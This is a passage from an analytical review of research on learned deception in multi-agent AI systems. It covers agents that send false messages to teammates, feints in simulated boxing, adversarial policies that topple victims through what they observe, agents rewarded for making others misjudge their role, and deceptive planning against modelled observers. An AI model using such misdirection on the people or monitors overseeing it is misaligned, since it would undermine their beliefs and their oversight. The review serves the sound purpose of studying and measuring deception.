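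In two of the tasks, six agents had to cover as much ground as possible, either across the whole grid or only in its right half. An agent earned a point for each cell that nobody had visited before, so every cell one agent took was lost to the others. In the third task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without colliding, and each earned a point for every step it spent at its goal.

The newcomer's reward depended only on its own points, with nothing for lying or for harming the team. Its training followed the gradient

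$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\,A^n(s)\Big]$$

where θ<sup>n</sup> stands for the newcomer's network weights, π<sup>j</sup>(a<sup>j</sup> | z) is the probability of agent *j*'s action given what all the agents observe, and A<sup>n</sup> is how much better than expected things went for the newcomer. The sum includes the other agents. Their actions depend on the newcomer's messages, so each update changes those messages in whatever way makes the others more likely to do things that benefit the newcomer.

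The table gives average returns per agent over 100 episodes. For comparison, members of the original cooperative team averaged 67.1, 52.9 and 29.1 on the three tasks.

| Task | Agent | Newcomer silent | Newcomer sends messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | Newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| | Teammates | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Right half | Newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
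| | Teammates | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reaching goals | Newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | Teammates | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the newcomer's return by 112% to 229%, although its returns varied widely between episodes. In the goal task, the silent newcomer's return had a standard deviation of 19.8, which was larger than its average.

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, the interpreter, to reconstruct cooperative agents' observations from their messages. It worked well on those messages but much worse on the newcomer's. By itself, this shows only that the newcomer used a different code. But the cooperative agents still interpreted messages using the old code, and in the examples shown, the decoded messages were false about where the newcomer had been or where it was going.

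They also trained another interpreter on what each agent's network held after it had combined the incoming messages, to reconstruct the agent's picture of which cells the team had covered. When the newcomer was sending messages, these pictures contained false information. This is as close to measuring beliefs as any experiment described so far, but the evidence consists of example images, with no figure for how much less accurate the pictures became. An interpreter can also recover information that an agent never uses, although the drop in the teammates' returns suggests that they did use the false information.

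Blumenkamp and Prorok ran a control to test why the newcomer sent false messages. They divided the grid in half and put the newcomer alone on one side and the team on the other. The agents could still communicate, but the newcomer had nothing to gain from where the others went. Its messages made no difference to anyone's return, and the researchers conclude that it had not learned adversarial communication.

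The newcomer's behaviour is therefore a strong candidate for learned misdirection. The listeners responded, their picture of the world became less accurate, the sender gained, and training changed the messages through the listeners' responses. But Blumenkamp and Prorok compare the newcomer's messages only with silence. They don't report what it would have earned by acting just as selfishly while sending accurate messages, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from sending false ones.

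The result also depends on the newcomer's unusual advantage of receiving a gradient calculated through other agents' networks. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to discover by trial and error which messages increase its reward. The teammates also could not adapt, so their understanding of the code was out of date as soon as the newcomer began to depart from it.

When the teammates resumed training, they recovered most of what they had lost, and the newcomer did worse than when it had been silent. The teammates may have learned to ignore its messages, or to read its new code and use the information against it. Calculating the CIC of those messages would help tell which happened. In either case, an interpreter trained on the old code could still label messages as false when they no longer misled anyone.

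### Recent measurements

Reward is still a common way to measure listening. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies three agents hunting prey on a ten-by-ten grid. It measures listening by how much reward rises when communication is on, and signalling by how similar the messages about the same kind of event are. In one episode, an agent found the prey and broadcast a message, and on the next step an agent that is blind by design turned round and headed towards the prey. The two measures suit a team with a shared goal, but between competitors, a rise in one agent's reward could come from either informing or misleading a listener.

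In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the sender recommends actions, and the receiver learns whether to follow them or act on its own. The receiver's choice is observable, but it may not reflect whether the receiver believes the recommendation. For dialogue, *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models the listener's beliefs explicitly and updates them by assuming that stated facts are probably true.

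In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents built on language models would respond to messages with no agreed meaning. Pairs of agents running the same model played four classic games of cooperation and conflict, for a total of 26,880 games across four models. In some conditions, the researchers told the agents to communicate by sending ten numbers of up to three digits each. In others, the agents produced numbers without being told to communicate, or a program inserted random numbers.

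The random numbers serve as a control, similar to Lowe and colleagues' scrambled messages. In single games, the agents' actions depended measurably on numbers that another agent had written, but not on random numbers presented in the same way. So the receivers were responding to something in the written numbers, although people found it hard to tell what. When told to communicate, all four models favoured a small set of numbers, many of them taken from the payoffs. The effect on play varied by model and was hard to predict.

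Buscemi and colleagues advise anyone monitoring agents for hidden coordination to look for patterns in the messages before looking at behaviour. This may reveal a channel, but it can't show that any agent is using it. Lowe and colleagues warn that the entropy of messages measures neither signalling nor listening. Entropy is low when a few symbols dominate, and it is zero for an agent that always sends the same symbol, even though such messages carry no information.

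It is also unclear what would make a number misleading in these games. Both agents know the payoffs, so a sender could mainly misrepresent its next move and its personality, cooperative or selfish, which the researchers assigned in secret. Asking the receiver to estimate both before and after it reads the numbers would show whether the numbers make its estimates more accurate.

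## Simulated fighters: feints, and opponents who cannot see them

A boxer throws half a punch at an opponent's head, pulls it back, and hooks to the waist. If the opponent raises their guard to block the first punch, the hook lands. The half-punch is a feint, a movement that looks like the start of one attack but prepares a different one. In *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, Liu and Peng (2024) define a feint as a sequence of actions that deceives opponents and soon leads to highly rewarded actions.

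Their definition assumes the deception. A simulated fighter might make the same half-punch to shift its weight, to fill time until it can attack, or because training rewarded it for moving its fists. The hook could then land for reasons unrelated to what the opponent expected.

### What is hidden when both bodies are visible

In poker and Stratego, the hidden information is a card or the identity of a piece, but in a fight each player may see every joint of the other's body and still not know what the other will do next.

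Suppose an attacker aims half its attacks at the head and half at the waist. Every attack on the head begins with an arm moving towards the head. So do two in five attacks on the waist, because the attacker feints first. When the defender sees the arm start towards the head, its probability for an attack on the waist should fall from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

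If the movement was a feint, it has shifted the defender's belief away from the truth, even though the defender knows exactly how often this attacker feints. The poker bluff worked the same way.

This calculation assumes that the attacker has already settled on the hook when its arm starts to move. A fighter whose policy has no memory chooses each action using only what it observes at that moment, so it may not choose between finishing the punch and pulling it back until the arm is halfway out. A defender that knows the policy and sees everything the policy responds to can then work out the true probability of each next move. It may still guard the wrong place through bad luck, but the half-punch hasn't misled it. To mislead such a defender, the attacker needs a plan that the defender can't see, stored in memory or in a part of the body that is out of view. If the defender's expectations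 are wrong or out of date, the attacker can mislead it without any plan.

In a simulator, an experimenter can find the correct forecast by restarting the bout many times from the moment the arm starts to move, with the attacker's memory intact, and counting how often each attack follows. Nearly all the restarts will end in the same attack if the attacker has a plan. Otherwise, the counts will show the odds the defender should have expected.

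### Feints cut from real punches

Feints can emerge from solving a game without anyone designing them. In *Character Animation in Two-Player Adversarial Games*, Wampler, Andersen and colleagues (2010) used game theory to generate controllers for animated characters that act simultaneously. The controllers plan ahead and randomise their moves, and they produced feints and other misdirection that exploits an adversary's possible strategies. Bluffing in Kuhn's poker game arises from the payoffs in much the same way.

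Liu and Peng instead build the feints into their boxing game, which uses 22 behaviours from Mixamo, an animation library. A behaviour, such as a cross punch, is a sequence of actions, and an action is the movement a fighter makes in one time step. The 22 behaviours contain over 250 actions in total.

They divide an attack into three parts. The fighter stretches out towards the opponent, makes contact, and retracts. Because a body usually has to return to roughly the posture it started in, the retraction looks much like the stretch in reverse. One can write a punch as A B C H C′ B′ A′, where H is the hit and A′ is nearly the same posture as A. Liu and Peng use three templates to cut feints from such a sequence:

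- Find two similar postures, such as C and C′, remove everything from one to the other, and join what is left, which gives A B B′ A′.
- Stop partway through the stretch and play it backwards, which gives A B B A.
- Build a feint in the same way from the end of the retraction.

The results are palindromes or close to it. They look natural because the joints never jump between positions, and the fighter returns to a posture from which it can attack. Liu and Peng reason that a half-finished attack will deceive opponents because it is so similar to a real one. That is plausible, but it depends on what the opponent can see. Their game tracks the position of each player's limbs to determine which moves are physically possible, but they don't specify whether the opponent's policy also receives this information.

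Since a feint gains nothing by itself, the Dual-Behavior Model always pairs it with an attack. The program picks the attack first and then searches backwards for a feint that ends in a suitable posture. For example, a feint that ends with the left foot forward can't precede a punch that starts with the right foot forward. The fighter's ordinary policy doesn't choose its actions until the pair is complete, so the fighter has a plan that its opponent can't see.

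The length of the feint also matters, because the real attack has to arrive after the opponent finishes defending and before its next punch would land. In the paper's main illustration, a fake punch to the head also draws the opponent's guard upwards, and a hook to the waist then knocks the opponent down.

### What triggers a feint, and what it earns

Each feinting fighter has an ordinary policy and a second policy for feints. The program considers a feint when the fighter is close to a posture for a valuable attack, but its ordinary policy is unlikely to choose that attack because the other players' current actions would probably counter it. The program then simulates the feint, the attack and a few further steps, and compares the score with that from simulating the ordinary policy for the same number of steps. If the first score is higher, the fighter carries out the feint and the attack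 in the real game.

The short-term part of the score covers the feint, which runs from step $t_0$ to step $t_0+t_f$, and the attack, which ends at step $t_0+t_s$:

$$R_{\text{short}} = \sum_{t=t_0}^{t_0+t_f} \alpha^{\text{feint}}_t R_t + \sum_{t=t_0+t_f+1}^{t_0+t_s} \alpha^{\text{attack}}_t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the game's reward at step $t$. The weights on the feint are small and those on the attack are large, so the fighter isn't penalised much for a few steps that earn nothing. The long-term part covers the steps after the attack, up to a horizon $T$:

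$$R_{\text{long}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=t_0+t_s+1}^{T} \beta_t R_t$$

The weights $\beta_t$ distinguish these later rewards from the immediate ones. The short-term part starts at 0.67 of the combined score and the long-term part at 0.33, and training adjusts these proportions.

Neither formula includes the opponent's expectations. Suppose the feint earns 0, the attack earns a weighted 10, and the long-term part comes to 2. The combined score is 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 2 = 7.36, whether the opponent raised its guard because of the feint or never had its guard up.

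Liu and Peng add a diversity reward for what they call the spatial advantage of a feint, which they describe as making opponents deviate from their policies. It measures how far the feint policy changes the distribution of situations and actions in the game:

$$R_{\text{spatial}} = D_f\big(\rho_{\pi'_i,\,\pi_{-i}}\ \big\|\ \rho_{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}\big)$$

The distribution ρ describes how often each combination of situation and actions occurs. The fighter uses the feint policy π′<sub>i</sub> in the left distribution and its ordinary policy π<sub>i</sub> in the right one, while the other players keep the same policies, π<sub>−i</sub>, in both. *D*<sub>f</sub> measures how far apart the two distributions are.

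This reward can rise when opponents respond to a feint, but it also rises when only the feinting fighter moves differently. For example, a fighter would earn it by starting to move differently around a sandbag. Another bonus rewards feint policies only for having payoffs against a pool of opponents that differ from those of the fighter's existing policies. Both may make the fighter less predictable, but it can earn them without misleading an opponent.

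The simulated comparison looks more like a counterfactual listener test, because it compares outcomes with and without the feint. If the simulated opponents use their real policies, their reactions to the feint affect the result. But the two simulations differ in the fighter's posture, timing and choice of attack as well as in what the opponent sees, so a higher score doesn't show which of these differences caused it.

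### More reward, but no record of the guard

Liu and Peng tested the feints with four standard learning algorithms. In one-on-one fights, they trained both players for 75,000 game iterations. Without feints, the players ended with similar rewards under three of the algorithms. Under the fourth, MASAC, one player pulled ahead, though not steadily. When that player could feint, it gained a clear lead under all four.

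They then gave feints to one of the six players in a three-against-three game and trained for 150,000 iterations. The feinting player earned more reward than both its opponents and its teammates. Each player had its own reward, so teammates did not have to cooperate.

The results are reward curves without error bars. Liu and Peng explain that exact reward values were not their main concern, but the omission makes it hard to tell how much the advantage would vary between training runs.

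They also added feints to a six-player game based on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and measured exploitability, the total amount that players could gain by switching to their best responses. It was about 0.049 with feints and 0.097 without them, which suggests that the feinting policies were closer to an equilibrium. However, Liu and Peng calculated exploitability with their own reward formula, including the bonuses for diversity.

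None of these measurements shows where the opponents held their guard or what attack they expected. The feinting player could also simulate several steps ahead and choose from ready-made combinations, which the other players couldn't, so it might have scored more even if its opponents had ignored every feint. A fairer comparison would give another player the same program but replace each feint with a pause or a harmless step of equal length. If that player scored equally well, the feints themselves would have added nothing to the first player's score.

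The opponents kept learning throughout, so they had a chance to discover that some punches stop halfway. The feinting player still kept its lead. Its feints may have misled even opponents who expected them, as in the calculation above, or its advantage may never have depended on misleading anyone.

### Blinding the victim

Hiding a fighter from its opponent directly tests whether the fighter wins through what the opponent sees. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. One of their games, You Shall Not Pass, resembles the runner and guard on the grid. A runner tries to cross a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there. Each player observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the other's joints.

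In earlier work, the runner had trained by self-play against older versions of its opponent. For the games in the study, this training took between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. They call the blocker the adversary and the runner its victim. The adversary had no access to the victim's network, and its reward depended only on whether it won.

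The adversary lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary never stood up or learned to block, yet it won 86% of bouts, compared with 47% for a normal blocker that had trained alongside the runner.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the blocker's position in the runner's input with a fixed value from a typical starting position, so whatever the blocker did, the runner's network saw it as still standing there. They left the rest of the game unchanged.

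| Blocker | Bouts the blocker wins when the runner sees it | Bouts the blocker wins when the runner's view is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Freezing the view hurt the runner against the normal blocker, because it can't avoid a blocker it can't see. Against the adversary, freezing the view raised the runner's share of wins from 14% to 99%. If the adversary had been winning by tripping the runner or blocking it, the runner would have done no better with its view frozen, and probably worse. So the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed.

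The comparison with the normal blocker is essential. If the frozen view had helped the runner against every opponent, the runner might simply have been bad at using that part of its input. The frozen view also uses a value familiar from training, whereas setting the input to zero could have disrupted the network by itself, as switching off a communication channel can.

### Unfamiliar input and false beliefs

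The adversary's behaviour meets three of the four conditions for learned misdirection. The runner responds to what it sees, the adversary gains through that response, and training favoured the adversary's postures because of that gain. The experiment does not show that the behaviour meets the fourth condition, which is that the runner's beliefs move away from the truth. The adversary lay in plain view, and it is hard to say what false belief the runner would have held about it.

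A better explanation is that the adversary's postures pushed the runner's network into states where it no longer controlled the body well. Gleave and colleagues recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity produced by a normal opponent. Under that model, adversaries produced the least likely activity, followed closely by an opponent moving at random.

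But unfamiliarity only partly explains the runner's losses. In You Shall Not Pass, an opponent that moved at random won less than 1% of bouts, and so did one that lay limp. The runner could cope with most strange opponents, but not with the particular postures the adversary had found. In the scheme that Smit presents, this resembles coercion more than signalling, because training shaped the adversary's postures but did not shape the runner's fall as a response to them.

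In a sumo game from the same study, the adversary can't lie down, because it loses if it falls first, so it kneels in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts. The adversary may only have taken up a stable posture that the victim had never learned to tackle, without creating any false expectation. Saying that it lured the victim into an attack could therefore be misleading.

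The adversary succeeds because it causes activity in the runner's network that is very unlike the activity in normal bouts, which would also make the runner's beliefs difficult to measure. One could train a second network to predict the blocker's next move from the activity in the runner's network. But it would be trained on normal bouts, so its predictions might be meaningless in bouts against the adversary. Blumenkamp and Prorok's interpreter had a similar problem with the selfish agent's messages.

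Gleave and colleagues also retrained the runner, playing it against either the adversary or the normal blocker in each bout. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the original had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Freezing the runner's view of its opponent should not help much against that, because the obstacle is physical. So retraining removed one way of influencing the runner through its observations, but the next adversary used physical contact instead.

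Like positive listening, influence through what the victim sees is necessary for misdirection but not sufficient. Blinding the victim to the sender can rule out misdirection if the sender still does just as well. Establishing misdirection also requires some evidence of what the victim expected.

### Hiding only the feint

Freezing the defender's view for a whole bout would be a poor test of feints. The attacker from the earlier calculation begins every attack on the head, and two in five attacks on the waist, with a movement towards the head. A defender that guards its head whenever it sees this movement, and its waist otherwise, is right 80% of the time. The feints fool it in the other 20%. With its view frozen, it would have to guess and would be right only half the time. Because the defender would do worse, an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the feints hadn't been misleading it.

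If the mask hides only the feints, the same defender never sees a false movement towards the head, so it guards the correct place every time and its success rate rises from 80% to 100%. The mask should therefore cover the feint and end before the follow-up attack begins.

The experimenter would first need a rule for finding feints that doesn't depend on whether they worked, because choosing only those that preceded a hit would guarantee that feints appeared effective. Liu and Peng's program inserts the feints, so it marks them automatically. For a fighter that learned feints by itself, the rule might select every attack that reverses before contact and is followed by a different attack within half a second.

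The attacker's body should make the same movements whether or not the defender sees the feint. To hide the feint, the experiment would keep feeding the defender's network the attacker's guard stance from just before it. Liu and Peng's templates suit this because a near-palindrome ends close to where it began. When the defender's real view returns, the attacker's fists are roughly where the defender last saw them, so they don't appear to jump.

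Several comparisons would help to separate the possible explanations:

| Attacker's movements | What the defender sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feint, then hook | Everything | Starting point for the other conditions |
| Feint, then hook | Guard stance, then hook | Whether seeing the feint matters |
| Feint, then hook | Random arm movement, then hook | Whether any odd movement would do |
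| Pause, then hook | Everything | Whether the feint helps the attacker's body or timing |
| Hook with no feint | Guard stance before the hook | What losing sight of the attacker costs |

Suppose the hook lands 60% of the time after a visible feint and 35% after a hidden one. Suppose also that masking the same number of steps before an ordinary hook raises its success from 30% to 40%, because the defender misses some early signs of it. Masking by itself then helps the attacker, so it can't explain why hooks land less often when the feint is hidden. The defender must have been reacting to the feint in a way that helped the attacker.

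An attacker that can see the defender may change its follow-up attack if the guard stays low. The experimenter could replay the attacker's recorded joint commands so that it throws the same hook every time, but then the hook may miss only because the defender has stepped elsewhere. Running the test with a recorded hook and again with an attacker free to react would show how much the choice affects the result.

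Counting hits would not solve the problem raised by the runner in You Shall Not Pass, so the experimenter should also record where the defender's guard is when the hook begins. If feints to the head send the guard up and feints to the waist send it down, the defender is treating each feint as the attack it resembles. If both make it stumble, or if random arm movements work equally well, the attacker has probably found a weakness in the defender's control of its body. As another check, if the defender mistakes a feint for a real punch, its network activity during the feint should resemble the activity at the start of a real punch.

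A guard position is only indirect evidence of what the defender believes, since it might keep its guard high for other reasons. One could estimate its beliefs more directly by training a belief network like Ataraxos's on bouts from the defender's own training, then comparing the probability the network assigns to the hook before and after the feint.

To test whether training favoured the feints for their effect on the defender, one would train new attackers against defenders that never see the attacker's fists and count how often feints appear. Mitri and colleagues did something similar with blind robots. Liu and Peng's program always has feints available, so one could count how often it uses them.

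### Fencers and boxing robots

The masking experiment needs fighters that feint and opponents that respond, and physical self-play doesn't necessarily produce either. *Learning Optimal Fencing Strategies using Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated MuJoCo Environment* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, trained a humanoid to fence with an épée by self-play. After 50 million steps, the fencer scored in about 80% of episodes. It developed a stable en garde stance and a forward shift of weight that resembled a lunge, neither of which the reward explicitly encouraged, but it did not develop feints or parries.

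The thesis attributes this to a policy without memory, episodes that ended at the first touch, and a simplified body. Without memory, a policy would struggle to keep to a plan that the opponent can't see. The absence of parries may be just as important, because a feint works by drawing out a defence, and a fencer gains nothing by pretending to attack opponents that never learn to parry. An experimenter could test this by training a fencer against opponents that can already parry.

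*RoboStriker*, a humanoid boxing system, has a better starting point because it learned from professional boxers. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded about 14 minutes of the boxers' strikes, defences and footwork, and doubled the data by mirroring it. One network learned to reproduce these movements on a simulated Unitree G1 robot with 29 joints. A second network compressed them into a code of 32 numbers. The simulated robots then learned to fight by choosing codes instead of controlling each joint. They practised first against a stationary opponent and then in self-play, which mixed current and past behaviour to keep training from cycling through the same strategies.

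In a later version of the paper, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that RoboStriker won 76% of bouts against a boxer that had trained only against its opponent's latest policy. RoboStriker landed 68.5% of its punches against that boxer, and was within striking distance and facing its opponent 82% of the time. They also ran the policies on two physical robots.

Both versions mention counterpunches and slips, in which a boxer moves out of the way of a punch. The researchers identified these by looking at images of the simulated bouts. Neither version reports feints or a test in which one boxer can't see the other. A slip would suggest that the boxer responds to incoming punches, but judging from images alone, it may just move that way regularly and sometimes avoid a punch by luck. Freezing its view of the opponent's fists would test this too.

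If feints did appear in RoboStriker, misleading the opponent would not be the only possible reason. Part of the reward goes to movements that resemble the recorded boxers, so any feints in the recordings could survive as imitation. Another part goes to moving a fist quickly towards the opponent's torso, even without contact. In the early version, the reward for one fist, before weighting, is

$$e^{-d} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(s - 0.8)}}$$

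where *d* is the distance from the fist to the torso in metres and *s* is the fist's speed towards it in metres per second. A fist 30 centimetres away and moving at 1.2 metres per second earns about 0.73, out of a maximum of 1. A boxer can therefore earn something for a half-punch that its opponent ignores, although landing a punch earns far more.

The boxers also see less of each other than a spectator does. Yin and colleagues give each boxer the positions of its own fists relative to the opponent's torso, and of the opponent's fists relative to its own torso. These observations don't include speeds, and they define the policy as a response to the current observation alone. A half-extended arm therefore looks the same to the defender whether it is extending or retracting. A near-palindromic feint could keep the defender's guard up during the retraction as well, partly because the defender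 can't see which way the fist is moving.

This simple input would make the masking experiment easy to run. To hide a feint, an experimenter would need to freeze only six numbers in the defender's input, the coordinates of the opponent's two fists.

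## Agents rewarded for what others believe

Most of the agents described so far were not rewarded for what others believed, so explaining their behaviour meant working out what training had favoured. A designer can settle part of that question in advance by rewarding an agent when others hold false beliefs about that agent. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents this way in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*.

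### Six soldiers and a general

Their game, Rescue the General, takes place on a map of 32 by 32 tiles. Four blue soldiers know which direction the general is in, and at least two of them have to drag the general to the edge of the map. One red soldier has to find and kill the general. One green soldier earns a point for each tree it harvests and has no stake in the rescue.

Blue and green soldiers can see up to five tiles away, and red can see six. Only red can see which team the others belong to. Everyone else sees an identifying colour for each soldier, so they can remember what it did earlier but have to guess its role. They can't send messages and have to judge one another by movements and shots. Red gets 10 points if the general dies, 5 if time runs out and −10 if blue completes the rescue.

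### A bonus for being misread

Aitchison and colleagues call their method Bayesian belief manipulation. Suppose another soldier sees the red agent take an action *a*. By Bayes's rule, that soldier's probability for the agent's true role is multiplied by

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a \mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a \mid h)\,P(z)}$$

Here π<sub>z</sub> is the policy of a soldier with role *z*, π<sub>*</sub> is the policy of the agent's true role, and *P(z)* is the probability the observer currently assigns to role *z*. The history *h* is the observer's estimate of what the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action makes its true role look less likely to the observer and negative if it makes that role look more likely.

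For example, a blue observer who knows only the size of each team gives any other soldier a probability of 0.2 of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. Suppose a green soldier would walk to a tree with probability 0.6, and a red or blue one with probability 0.1. If the red soldier walks to the tree, ρ is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, the observer's probability for red drops to 0.1, and the bonus is 0.69. If the red soldier instead fires a shot that a red soldier would fire with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.05, the observer's probability for red rises to 0.71, and the bonus is −1.27.

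The history matters because observers can interpret the same shot differently. Shooting at the general looks like a red move to a blue soldier who knows that the shooter can see the general, but it reveals less to a soldier who doesn't know this. The red agent therefore has to estimate what each observer thinks the red agent has seen.

Reconstructing that whole history would take a lot of computation, so Aitchison and colleagues trained a second network to predict the quantities in the formula directly. For every other soldier, it predicts what role that soldier believes the agent has and what that soldier expects the agent to do now in each possible role. The researchers had access to the other agents' actual predictions during training and used them as the correct answers. The agents no longer need this network once training ends.

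The bonus doesn't depend on how the observer acts, so a red soldier would still earn it if the blue soldiers held false beliefs but never acted on them. Earning the bonus therefore doesn't show that misleading others helps red win.

### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues ran the training eight times, each for 300 million interactions. In four of the runs, the red soldier received the bonus, which made up about a quarter of its reward. The table gives results from the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

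| | Red without the bonus | Red with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue gives to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score per game | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Red's score improved, but only slightly. Red loses 10 points for a rescue and gains at least 5 for any other result, so a score of −7.21 means that it still lost more than four games in five. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but reached about the same results.

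It is less clear whether blue's beliefs moved away from the truth or only stayed vague. Aitchison and colleagues say a blue soldier who knew its own role and guessed the rest from the team sizes would score 0.659, so the deceptive red soldiers left blue worse off than if it had observed nothing. But 0.659 is well within the uncertainty around 0.617. It also isn't clear how they arrived at 0.659. In a full game with six soldiers, the same guesses score 0.53 on an ordinary average, or 0.45 on the geometric average they use. If the right baseline is that low, blue still learned something from watching, and the result looks more like concealment.

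The average also covers every soldier's role, so blue might have scored worse because it mistook green for red. Blue's probability that the red soldier is red would be more relevant. These beliefs also come from the prediction network, which shares no weights with the network that chooses blue's actions. As with the interpreter that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained, the prediction network's output may include beliefs that the agent doesn't act on.

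The researchers also calculated the bonus for soldiers that never received it. Blue soldiers learned to act honestly, which makes sense because they have to find one another. Red soldiers without the bonus did not learn to deceive. But green, whose only reward was for harvesting trees, started out honest and became increasingly deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to pose as green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, green is a better example of misdirection arising from ordinary rewards than red. One could test this explanation by retraining green among blue soldiers that never shoot at it.

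### Even odds or a false lead

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018), by Strouse and colleagues, also adds a term for what an agent's actions reveal. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\, I(A;G \mid S)$$

where *I(A; G | S)* is the mutual information between its action and its goal in a given state. With a positive β, the agent learns to signal its goal. With a negative β, it pays a penalty for every bit of information its actions give away.

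The game with two exits shows how this penalty differs from the bonus. A guard that gives the true exit a probability of 0.5 has no idea which exit is the true one, and a guard that gives it 0.1 is badly wrong. Suppose a straightforward runner takes its first step towards its exit nine times in ten, a second runner chooses its first step by tossing a coin, and a third steps away from its exit nine times in ten. A trusting guard assumes that every runner is straightforward, so when it sees a step to the west, it lowers its probability for the east exit from 0.5 to 0.1. The table uses natural logarithms.

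| Runner | Mutual information | Trusting guard's average belief in the true exit | Average bonus with a trusting guard | Average bonus with a guard that knows the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 0.37 | 0.82 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.37 | 0.18 | 1.39 | −0.37 |

The information penalty is the same for the straightforward and reversed runners, because someone who knew their habits could infer equally much from either one's moves. Only the runner who tosses a coin avoids the penalty, so agents trained with it learn concealment. The reversed runner earns more of the bonus, but only while the guard is trusting.

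The last column reflects a general rule. If the observer knows an agent's policy and what the agent has seen, the average of log ρ over the agent's own actions is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is never negative, so the average bonus is never above zero, and the agent maximizes it by acting the same way whatever its role. Averaged over all roles, the bonus is the negative of the mutual information between role and action. The bonus therefore teaches misdirection only if the observer is wrong about the agent's policy or what it has seen. In Rescue the General, any average bonus above zero must have come from errors in the others' predictions of red's policy, or from differences between what red saw and what they thought it saw.

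A positive bonus doesn't prove that beliefs moved away from the truth on average. The runner that tosses a coin earns an average bonus of 0.51 from the trusting guard, although the guard's belief in the true exit still averages 0.5. This happens because the bonus is logarithmic, so lowering the belief from 0.5 to 0.1 increases the bonus more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces it.

Researchers on planning have names for these two aims. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, describe deception as hiding truths, conveying falsities, or both, and call the first dissimulation and the second simulation. They measure dissimulation by the entropy of the observer's belief:

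$$-\sum_i P(g_i)\log_2 P(g_i)$$

If an observer considers two goals equally likely, the entropy of its belief is 1 bit. The entropy is 0.47 bits whether the observer assigns a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 to the true goal, so entropy can't distinguish a misled observer from a well-informed one.

Lewis and Miller's agent first rules out actions that make too little progress towards its real goal, then favours those that leave a modelled observer most uncertain. They found that the agent had to practise this behaviour during training. An earlier method trained a separate honest agent for each possible goal and combined what they had learned. Its paths were 1.6 times as long as the shortest route, because the honest agents had rarely visited the places an ambiguous path passes through. Lewis and Miller's method produced paths 1.1 times as long as the shortest route.

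### Planning with the observer's belief in the state

In *Deception in Optimal Control*, Ornik and Topcu (2018) reward the agent for completing a task, but the reward depends on what an observer believes at the time. They treat the agent's position *s* and the observer's belief *B* as a single state, and replace the ordinary reward with a belief-induced reward *L(s, B, a)*. Deceptive planning is then an ordinary planning problem over a larger set of states.

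In their main example, robbers earn 10 for each time step they spend at one of three banks, but lose 10 per step while the police suspect the right bank. After each move, the police keep their current suspicion with probability 0.9. Otherwise they choose a suspected target from the banks that the robbers just moved closer to, if any. Robbers who go straight to the bank and stay there end up losing 10 on nearly every step. The best plan is to stay until the police catch on, head for another bank until the police suspect that one, and then return. This plan earns about 3.9 per step and works indefinitely because these police remember only their latest suspicion.

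Forbidding the robbers to enter one of the two false banks barely changed their earnings, but forbidding them to enter both lowered their earnings considerably.

In a second example, the observer knows the goal but not always where the agent is. The agent can take a penalty to use camouflage, which works 90% of the time. This observer assumes that an agent it can't see is still where it last appeared. The agent stays hidden at its goal until the observer finds it, walks away in plain view, and then returns under camouflage. Hiding the return leaves the observer with a false belief about where the agent is, even though nothing the agent showed it was false.

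Ornik and Topcu define deception as any use of knowledge of an observer's beliefs, or of how those beliefs affect the reward, to plan better. This covers both the false approach to another bank and the camouflage. Read literally, it also covers an agent that gets more reward by helping an observer understand it. To tell whether an agent that meets the definition misled the observer, one still has to check whether the observer's beliefs became more or less accurate.

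Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, are more specific about the result they want:

- **Diversionary deception** leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the goal.
- **Targeted deception** leads it to a particular wrong conclusion.
- **Equivocal deception** makes the real goal and a chosen false one look equally likely.

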